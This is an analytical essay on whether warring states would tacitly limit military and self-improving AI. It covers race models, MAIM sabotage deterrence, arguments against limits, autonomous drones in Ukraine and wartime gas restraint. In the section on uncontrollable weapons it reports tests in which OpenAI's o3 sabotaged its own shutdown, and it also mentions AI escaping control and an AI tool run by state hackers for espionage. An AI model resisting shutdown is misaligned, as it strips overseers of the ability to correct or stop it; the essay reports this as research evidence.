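The winning side can see this too. Suppose both governments put p at 30%. In a stalemate, each would hold back if it were at least 38% sure that the other would. Once one side started to lose, it would race, and the winning side, expecting this, would race as well, because a government joins a race when its p is below 50%. A limit that both had kept for a year could collapse after one side had a bad month at the front, even if both still put p at 30%.

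Hatred of the enemy has a similar effect. A race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) includes a number between 0 and 1 called enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains as a measure of how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. In the example, a government that thinks defeat is as bad as losing control sets D equal to L. The threshold for a losing side then rises to 100%, so it would race whatever the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about this from the writers who proposed MAIM. They note that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war, and warn that similar reasoning might lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

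In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice added to the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

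Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Most clearly, participants became more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models.

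One of the failed hypotheses is a problem for the view that fear restrains the builder. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, even though they would suffer the setback themselves. Game players differ from wartime cabinets, and a setback in a game is far milder than extinction, but the result does not support the idea that people hold back more as their own danger grows.

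Losing a war may also take away a country's means to race. If its data centres and power stations are under attack, it may want a breakthrough more than ever but be less able to achieve one. However, a country could be losing the war at sea, for example, and still be ahead in AI.

### When the two sides estimate the risk differently

Governments can only estimate p, the probability of losing control. One might put it at 5% and its enemy at 30%, perhaps because they have different systems or different scientists. The first would then race even if it were sure that the second would not.

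Restraint can also fail when both estimates are high. If both governments privately put the risk at 30% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%, each will expect the other to race and will race too. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that in peacetime, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AI exceed the advantage of being first, but that governments will keep favouring speed until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

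Rendall and colleagues point to the unilateralist's curse. When several actors disagree about the danger of a step that would affect everyone, and each can take it alone, the least cautious one tends to decide the outcome. In a war, this could be a single ally or a military agency with its own programme, as well as the enemy government.

Whether leaders hold back may also depend on whether they judge the risk one generation of AI at a time or across the whole programme. If each new generation carried a 3% chance of losing control, ten generations would carry about 26%. A government that considered the whole programme might stop, while one that approved each generation separately, hoping that the next would win the war, would weigh only a 3% risk each time. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds cumulative risk to a series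 of race models and finds that it could create conditions for cooperation. For that to happen, leaders would have to consider the cumulative risk.

A government that is more worried than its enemy might stop on its own. In the worked example this lowers the overall danger, because one racing side carries a 20% risk and two together carry 36%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gets the opposite result in a simulation of a leader and a follower. When the leader slowed its research to cap its own risk while the follower kept racing, the danger from the leader's systems fell, but the chance of a global catastrophe rose from 80% to 97%. Slowing the leader by making it use older models for research raised the chance to 87%. The risk rose because the follower had time to catch up and bring its own, less careful systems to full strength. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, but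 they show that one side's caution cannot replace mutual restraint.

### How supporters can reply

Supporters can object that the worked example makes racing look too useful to the losing side, because it assumes that a controlled system would reverse the defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even a lead in peacetime would bring dominance. AI may improve gradually, an enemy may steal the model or attack the project, and it takes time to turn better software into weapons. Let w be the chance that a controlled system arrives in time to win the war, and suppose the side is defeated otherwise. Racing then pays when

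p < w(G + D)/[w(G + D) + L − D].

The threshold is the original 55% when w = 1. It falls to about 38% if the system has an even chance of rescuing the losing side, and to 11% if the chance is one in ten. A government weeks from collapse would have almost no reason to start training a new system. The worst case is a government that expects to lose slowly and already has a system close to completion.

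The winning side can also make defeat less frightening. If it offers terms that reduce D from 50 to 10, the highest risk that the losing side would accept drops from 55% to 18%. Limited war aims would then partly substitute for a limit on AI, while demands for unconditional surrender would make the losing side willing to accept more risk. None of the writers discussed here proposes limited war aims for this purpose, but the idea follows from their reasoning.

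Their most distinctive reply is that a shared danger can be demonstrated to an enemy. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing ways to control AI, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. By extension, a government at war could publish an experiment in which a model escaped its controls, in enough detail for the enemy's scientists to repeat it on their own models instead of taking the government's word for it. An enemy has no similar way to test a promise not to use gas.

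The enemy might still suspect a trick to slow it down, or decide that its own engineers were more careful. An experiment on today's models might not settle the argument about the next generation. Each side also has less incentive to share what it knows about failures that stay inside the builder's own networks, because it might be glad to see its enemy suffer them.

Sharing a convincing warning strengthens restraint by raising the enemy's estimate of p, but sharing a safety method that works can weaken restraint because it lowers p itself. If a new method cut the risk from 20% to 5%, both sides in the worked example would go from a trust dilemma back to a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. Each would then expect to lose about 10 points, which is much better than losing 36 by racing at the old risk, but worse than the stalemate they could have kept.

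## The view that only a threat of sabotage would restrain a rival

A government that barely fears its own AI may still fear what its rivals would do to stop it. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on that fear, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

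Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. It could use the system to dominate every other country, or it could lose control of it and put every country at risk, including those that had no part in building it. Rivals would therefore have reason to act without knowing which outcome was more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and think that a state that expected sabotage would not try to build superintelligence.

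Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human researchers. The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly would give the other side chances to back down.

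Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project was complete. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that MAIM can work without anyone knowing who the saboteur is. However, AI projects must remain vulnerable to sabotage. They argue that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They advise governments against hardening their projects in ways that rivals would find threatening. They hope for stability only until states can agree on limits and inspect one another's data centres.

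### Whether a rival would see the project in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the line that the rival must not cross: the rival must have no way to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, and the state making the threat must be able to detect a crossing and to explain the line in advance. The other four are that the state can carry out the threat, that it is willing to do so, that the penalty is larger than the gain, and that the rival weighs losses against gains.

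Abecassis thinks that detection is the main weakness, because a recursion might finish before a foreign government could notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. But a slower recursion could still be hard to detect, because a company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, whether or not it intended to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable without training a new one. A state could also approach the limit in many small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify a war.

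Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia shows some restraint when flying aircraft near NATO countries, even though nobody has said exactly what would get them shot down. The threshold is vague in both examples, but they are of limited help because everyone would notice a blackout or a jet overhead, whereas an AI company could begin a recursion inside a data centre without any change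 visible from outside.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. Rivals could observe those activities more easily, but governments that respected this line would have to put off many of the benefits of AI.

### Whether sabotage would delay it for long enough

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers watch training closely and can restore a saved version if something goes wrong. They also run their chips in many places, so an attack on one site leaves the others working. In war games that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

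Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure, because the most powerful chips are still concentrated in relatively few places, and moving them underground would take time that a rival could use to catch up. A saboteur might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have, and either could be enough to stop an army from trusting it.

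The threat of sabotage may be a weak deterrent even if the sabotage would succeed. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND pointed out in 2025 that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. It may therefore have little reason not to continue.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of success, K the cost of the project, q the chance that rivals stop it, and F any further harm they inflict when they do. If holding back is worth 0, trying pays when

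**q < (V − K)/(V + F).**

Suppose V is 100 and K is 5. If rivals destroy only the project, so that F is 0, they must be at least 95% sure of stopping it before the attempt is no longer worthwhile. If they also inflict harm of 100, they need to be only about 48% sure. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, and warns that MAIM would therefore have to rely on attacking things other than AI, which is much more likely to lead to a general war. Fear of losing control would make the threat more effective, because it reduces V. If it halves V to 50, the required certainty falls from 48% to 30%.

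Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if rivals specifically targeted recursion. Both effects are plausible, but they would slow a race without preventing it.

### Whether the threat would lead to war

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will hold America back into three steps: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70% likely), China then attacks in ways that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal guesses, but the prediction can be doubtful even when each step is more likely than not.

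In peacetime, a state that attacked a data centre would risk war to prevent something that might never happen. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the victim could deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for instance, left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack.

If governments did believe in the threat, they might become too ready to act on it. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's laboratories with near paranoia and might attack because of a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself. They argue that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models, and that agreed steps short of war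 would give it something else to try. That is a fair answer if governments would plan sabotage anyway, but otherwise a doctrine of preparing for it could create the danger it is meant to manage.

Whether they would be depends on how much they think is at stake. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies a theory by the political scientist James Fearon about why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, don't show which algorithms are running inside. Another reason is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Delaney thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a lone superintelligence would bring decisive dominance, and nobody could hold a dominant state to its earlier promises. A reader who had looked into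 the same question replied that the chance was below 10%.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state be confident of disarming a nuclear power, because the defender can move its launchers, use decoys and deliver bombs by other routes. He therefore sees less reason for extreme measures to keep a rival from developing such AI first. In another chapter, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, cautions that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI even if those beliefs are wrong.

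*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, also ties the odds of an attack to leaders' beliefs, according to the newsletter Import AI. Warning governments about superintelligence might therefore persuade them to hold back, which is the hope behind the previous view, but it might also persuade them to bomb whoever did not. Patell and Guest place Burdette and co-authors among those who think preventive war least likely, and Hendrycks and co-authors among those who think it most likely.

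### Protecting the project or reassuring the rival

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure to make such attacks futile. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could seize control of the world. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also rely on resilience to deter conflict. These proposals conflict with MAIM, in which rivals are reassured by their ability to destroy one another's projects. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its own protection and the reassurance its vulnerability gives rivals.

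The strategy that Patell and Guest call restraint relies on a promise instead of a threat, and they see two obstacles to making that promise believable. Powerful AI might make the gains from breaking it so large that no ordinary penalty would deter leaders from doing so. Leaders who made the promise sincerely might also change their minds or lose office before they had to keep it.

Making a sacrifice up front does little to show a state's good faith. In many disputes, a state can prove it is serious by accepting a loss that a bluffer would refuse. With limits on AI, an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to accept the loss, because doing so gives it time to finish the system it will use to dominate the others. Other states can tell the two apart only if breaking the promise brings a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it.

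Patell and Guest look for measures that would deter or prevent the United States from attacking its rivals. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked. It could also build weapons that work only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically disable its own military data centres after an American first strike. All of these would require difficult technical work and a willingness to give up sovereignty that no American government has shown. A state could also escape the restrictions by building a new AI outside them. More modest steps include giving Congress more say over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

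Patell and Guest conclude that rivals would find such promises hard to believe if they were certain that America would gain dominance and wanted to use it. If rivals were unsure of both, a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. A war would remove much of the uncertainty about intentions. While American missiles were sinking Chinese ships, Beijing would find it hard to believe that Washington would never exploit a decisive advantage. A narrower promise, to leave the enemy's government and territory intact, would be easier to believe if American war aims had been limited from the start.

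### If the war has already begun

Writing on MAIM is mainly about preventing a war. Delaney remarks that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had broken out over Taiwan. Mueller notes that in such a war either power might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken or coerce its rival. Neither works out how this would affect deterrence, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their reasoning.

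War makes the threat easier to believe, since a state already at war doesn't have to start one to carry it out. But a threat deters only if the target can avoid the harm by complying, so the deterrent effect depends on how much more likely an attack becomes if a government races. The following figures are invented, and set a government's loss from an attack on its data centres at 100.

| Situation | Chance of attack if it holds back | Chance of attack if it races | Extra expected loss from racing |
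|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, with a credible threat | 0% | 80% | 80 |
| War, with data centres under routine attack | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| War, with data centres spared in all circumstances | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| War, with data centres spared until the enemy detects a race | 10% | 60% | 50 |

Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged by a drone that landed nearby, according to the company's account in Fortune (2026). An article from Georgia Tech calls this the first deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in wartime. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified the attack by saying the Bahrain site handled work for the American military. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run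 an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

Iran's strikes are weak evidence of how America and China would treat each other's data centres, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence and had no leading AI industry for the United States to threaten in return. But the Revolutionary Guard's reason for the strikes would apply to many large data centres in a war between the two countries, because both armed forces would be using AI.

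If the two sides routinely attacked each other's data centres, the threat of sabotage would lose most of its deterrent effect. A government whose data centres were being bombed anyway would gain almost no safety by giving up self-improving AI. It would have good reason to scatter and hide its remaining chips, which would make its work harder to see, and to finish a promising system before the next strike. It would also find it harder to learn which AI work its rival would not tolerate. In peacetime a mysterious failure at a training site might seem like a warning, but during a cyberwar it would look like one more attack.

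The bombing might still slow down both countries' AI, but by force rather than restraint. Some deterrence would survive if each side hit only data centres near the fighting and could still threaten the enemy's homeland sites, chip factories or power grid.

Alternatively, both sides might spare data centres in each other's homelands, out of fear for their own or of nuclear escalation. This could become a tacit limit, because the rule is simple and both governments would know at once if anyone broke it. But it would also protect the work done inside the data centres, just as China's air bases sheltered aircraft that fought over Korea. A government could race for superintelligence in a data centre that its enemy had chosen not to attack, so the easiest limit to keep might make AI development safer from attack without restricting it.

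The sanctuary would restrain AI only if each side were ready to strike the other's data centres when it saw signs of a forbidden project. A clear rule about strikes would then depend on a much less clear judgement about research. A false alarm could end the sanctuary for both sides and leave them with little to threaten afterwards. A government aware of this would hesitate to strike on uncertain evidence, and its enemy might count on that hesitation and keep moving towards a forbidden project in small steps.

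Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should build data centres in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that a rival could destroy them with less loss of life. If a country also kept its most advanced training separate from the computers that ran its war, an enemy could attack the training site alone and leave the rest of the sanctuary intact. But the government would have to keep some of its best chips out of the war effort to give its enemy that option.

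## The view that a state at war should not limit its AI

Few governments at war would willingly keep their best chips out of the fighting to reassure an enemy, and some writers think a state should refuse any limit on its AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes this case bluntly, though it is about peacetime treaties rather than tacit limits in war. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

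Dodge and Hochberg think that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, that each sees AI as a way to get its own, and that China will accept a limit only if it expects to gain on the United States. They also think AI is unsuited to limits. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting AI models wouldn't show whether a model that drafts legal briefs is also being used to write phishing emails. (They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.) They advise the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips, because "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one".

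### Weapons that work

This view has some historical support. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, compared attempts to regulate weapons ranging from poison and the crossbow to the atomic bomb, and concluded that a weapon's effectiveness may matter more than anything else to whether regulation succeeds. A weapon can be effective because it reaches previously unreachable enemies, or because it can win the war.

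In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the ban when it came up for renewal in 1907. Watts observes that even the prospect of human annihilation did not persuade the nuclear powers to accept specific rules on nuclear weapons under the law of war, and expects any new weapon with comparable power to win wars to be just as hard to regulate.

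Crootof (2015) similarly found that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could. She thought states were unlikely to negotiate a successful ban on autonomous weapons, partly because their armed forces already used some. Israel's Harpy, for example, finds and attacks radars by itself, and automatic guns on warships fire at incoming missiles and aircraft.

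States built nuclear bombs despite the danger to everyone, which weakens the hope that a shared danger would stop a race for self-improving AI. The nuclear case is weaker evidence against limits on use, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons but have not used them in war since 1945, although no specific rule of the law of war forbade it. Watts studied whether states would accept legal rules, but a state that rejects a rule against a weapon may still choose not to use it.

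Watts and Crootof disagree about gas, the main precedent for restraint in war. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective, while Crootof thinks they proved useful in many situations and that the ban on them is still one of the most successful. If Watts is right, the restraint on gas is weak evidence about AI, which armies expect to be very useful. But his explanation is hard to test, because a weapon that states have given up tends to look ineffective in hindsight.

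### Cheating and the cost of keeping a limit alone

Dodge and Hochberg believe that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. As evidence they cite trade agreements, whose benefits China accepted while using state power to block enforcement. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. A few months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a new world organisation for AI.

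They add that China is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. This argument depends on their claim that China would cheat, because if both countries stopped, the United States would keep its lead. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues still gives some reason to suspect the weaker side more, because in it the weaker state keeps racing at levels of danger that would make the stronger one pause.

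The argument about courts applies to treaties, but only weakly to tacit restraint. No court could hold an American president to a limit the country had never signed, and the president could drop it the day intelligence agencies reported a Chinese breach.

Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example also looks different in a war. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces, and the other powers knew but lacked the will to respond. Countries already at war would have the will, but they might not know about a violation. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks reliable verification of AI is nearly impossible because states can hide or falsify software and training data. He calls proposals for AI treaties and pauses "both unwise and unlikely to succeed", though he sympathises with their aims.

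China's conduct in trade and espionage shows that it will evade rules when it expects little punishment. But nearly every great power spies, and neither example involves a limit that China's enemy would also stop observing if China broke it.

A stronger argument starts from Dodge and Hochberg's point that a country that obeys a ban stops learning about the forbidden weapon, while a cheat keeps learning and may pull ahead. This matters most for self-improving AI, where months of missed research could be impossible to make up. An army that kept its autonomous drones out of battle could still build and test them at home, although it would learn less than an enemy using them in combat.

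They put the chance that any treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero". In the earlier worked example, a government that was certain its enemy was racing would race too, unless it put its own risk of losing control above 50%. So for anyone who accepts their judgement of China, restraint makes sense only if they also think AI is very dangerous.

### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

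The war between Russia and Ukraine has tested how long armies keep people in charge of weapons when doing so means hitting fewer targets. Both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said his unit could not have hit it without AI guidance.

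This guidance does parts of the pilot's job. Ukraine's long-range drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian ministry quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Near the target, an onboard computer takes over the steering.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. If only one side gave it up, that side would therefore need three to four times as many drones to hit the same number of targets. The distance at which software can recognise a target has also grown, from 300 metres to an average of about a kilometre in combat.

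The supply of skilled pilots is the other constraint. CSIS lists fatigue, stress and uneven skill among the problems that automation eases. The head of a Ukrainian drone company, quoted in The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*, wants a soldier with no piloting skills to be able to launch an attack from a phone app and have the drone find the target itself. Ferguson says that Ukraine makes and uses between 10,000 and 20,000 drones a day, and at that rate even a small saving in each pilot's time is valuable. The evidence on pilots is thinner than the evidence on jamming, but both support more automation.

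However, neither problem immediately requires a machine to choose whom to attack. If a pilot picks out a tank before the signal fails, the computer only has to follow it. Letting the computer choose becomes useful when the signal fails before the pilot has picked a target, or when an army wants to launch more drones than its pilots can watch. An army can also get around jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in charge. Russia introduced such drones in 2024, according to a Euromaidan Press timeline of the drone war. Crootof found that states give up a weapon more readily when another can do the same job.

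Ferguson thinks the need for speed will eventually override limits on military AI, since people could not react quickly enough to an attack by 10,000 AI-guided drones. This is a good argument for automatic defences, which navies have had for decades, but a weaker one for letting drones hunt people.

None of these pressures applies directly to self-improving AI. Jamming at the front doesn't stop researchers in a distant data centre from reviewing each new model. A government might rush them because it feared a rival's breakthrough, but it would be guessing about the rival's progress, whereas a drone unit can count its misses every day.

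### Whether Russia or Ukraine has held back

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. It had a small Nvidia computer where investigators expected an antenna, according to *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian forces had programmed in the approximate destination and left the drone to find a target there, probably propane tanks. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from the Norwegian site Tu.no, reports that they based this on unencrypted data from similar drones that had failed to explode, and that both armies had previously used AI only to hit targets that an operator had chosen.

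That may not have been the first such attack. According to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a connection") (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian developer told New Scientist that drones that found their own targets may have killed people in a test about two years earlier. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a drone that selects its own targets.

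Most attacks still involve a person. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, says current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering the final approach. Both governments say commanders make the final decision when battlefield software offers a choice of targets. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot check this, and that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests.

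There is little sign that either army held a working weapon in reserve because the enemy was doing the same, as one would expect if this were tacit restraint. When AI guidance became good enough, the armies used it. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of this guidance in Ukraine's short-range drones to 2025 and in its medium-range drones to 2026. Ukrainian officials reacted to the Zaporizhzhia strike with alarm, but they do not seem to have been holding back a similar weapon in return for Russian restraint.

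Technical limits and ordinary caution explain the remaining human role better than mutual restraint does. The Public reports that some Ukrainian developers think it dangerous to trust combat systems without human oversight, which would be a reason for caution whatever Russia did. The location of the July attack also fits this explanation. The drone was flying into a Ukrainian-held city, where a mistake was unlikely to kill Russian soldiers, and it still hit a wall. Better software would weaken both reasons for keeping a person involved. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on the battlefield within a few years.

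Diplomacy has not produced a limit on AI for the armies to observe. In late September 2026, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of a requirement for human control of lethal AI from a United Nations draft, according to a Washington Post report cited in РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* ("A year until war without people?").

The Ukrainian evidence therefore counts against tacit limits on autonomous weapons, but it is not decisive. Neither side had set a clear limit before the fighting began, and both added autonomous functions one at a time, so neither faced a single moment of first use. The war shows that armies will take small steps towards autonomy when each one brings more hits, but it shows much less about whether they would break a limit that both sides had recognised in advance.

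### A weapon that its owner cannot control

Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that AI may be hard to control. They cite tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They say that AI weapons are developing "a mind of their own" and that it is therefore important to control the spread of the most advanced systems. Yet they recommend going as fast as possible and do not explain how that would keep such a system under American control.

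In its AI strategy of January 2026, the American military argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. Imperfectly aligned AI does not fully share its makers' aims. The memo, from the Department of War (2026), gives leading projects six months to give users a first version. One team in Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* defended this order of priorities, arguing that falling behind in technology is the most dangerous risk.

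That may be right for most battlefield systems. A drone that attacks the wrong building can kill civilians or friendly troops, but the state that launched it survives and can correct the software. Armies can also test such weapons where there is little to hit by mistake. With self-improving AI, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it, so comparing the harm from delay with the harm from an ordinary accident is misleading.

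Watts's own evidence supports this reply. He ranks gas and biological weapons far below portable incendiary weapons, partly because they could blow back on the troops using them. A weapon is worth less to its owner if it threatens them, so the rule that effective weapons resist limits does not straightforwardly apply to an AI that might escape control. Crootof makes the related point that a weapon whose effects nobody can direct endangers the user's own forces as well as civilians.

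Even governments that reject arms control want to be able to control their own weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that American policy requires military AI to be controllable and to follow the commander's intent. A government that applied this requirement strictly might delay a dangerous system for its own safety. The requirement is therefore a starting point for restraint, although such a delay would not be tacit restraint and pressure to win could weaken the requirement.

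Supporters of restraint can also reply that Dodge and Hochberg attack a much broader limit than anyone needs. A state can give up one use of AI and keep the rest, even if AI is, as they say, essential to a great power. For instance, a state at war that kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons could still use AI to navigate drones and plan deliveries. Crootof attributes the ban on blinding lasers partly to its narrowness, since armies could keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

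This reply is weaker for self-improving AI. A halt might leave every existing model in service, but the army would go without better models that could improve nearly everything else it does. General-purpose models already help with such work. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on Russian operators who hand whole espionage and weapons-development tasks to AI agents. Even if the rule were easy to state, a wartime government might think it was giving up the next version of almost every system it had.

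## Why gas stayed unused in Europe while limits on submarines and bombing failed

When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany had accepted limits on gas, submarines and bombing, although their armed forces considered all three useful. The limit on submarines broke down within weeks and the limit on bombing within nine months, but the limit on gas lasted until Germany surrendered.

### The Geneva Protocol

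The ban on gas began as an attempt to control trade. Petersen (2025), in *The Polish Paradox*, traces it to a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, where the head of the American delegation, Theodore Burton, proposed banning the sale of poison gas for war. Chemicals for war were hard to distinguish from chemicals for industry, so the conference instead banned the use of gas and, at Poland's request, biological weapons. A government that tried to limit AI by restricting chips would have a similar problem, because the same chips can train military and commercial models.

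The Geneva Protocol let governments keep stocks of gas and retaliate with it, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s. Britain and Germany repeated the promise to each other when war broke out in 1939 (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*). Governments still expected gas warfare and kept preparing for it.

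### Gas between 1939 and 1945

The limit on gas nearly failed in the first month. Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed or injured several German soldiers with mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. The German command assumed, correctly, that Poland's high command had not ordered the attack, though Legro thinks this was more a hope than a conclusion from evidence. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Franz Halder stopped it, apparently because he feared that publicity would start a gas war.

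The historian Richard Overy, reviewing a book by Marion Dorsey in EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, says that Churchill considered using gas first in 1940 to slow a German landing in southern England. The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether he would have given the order. This is the clearest sign that Britain might have broken its promise if threatened with conquest.

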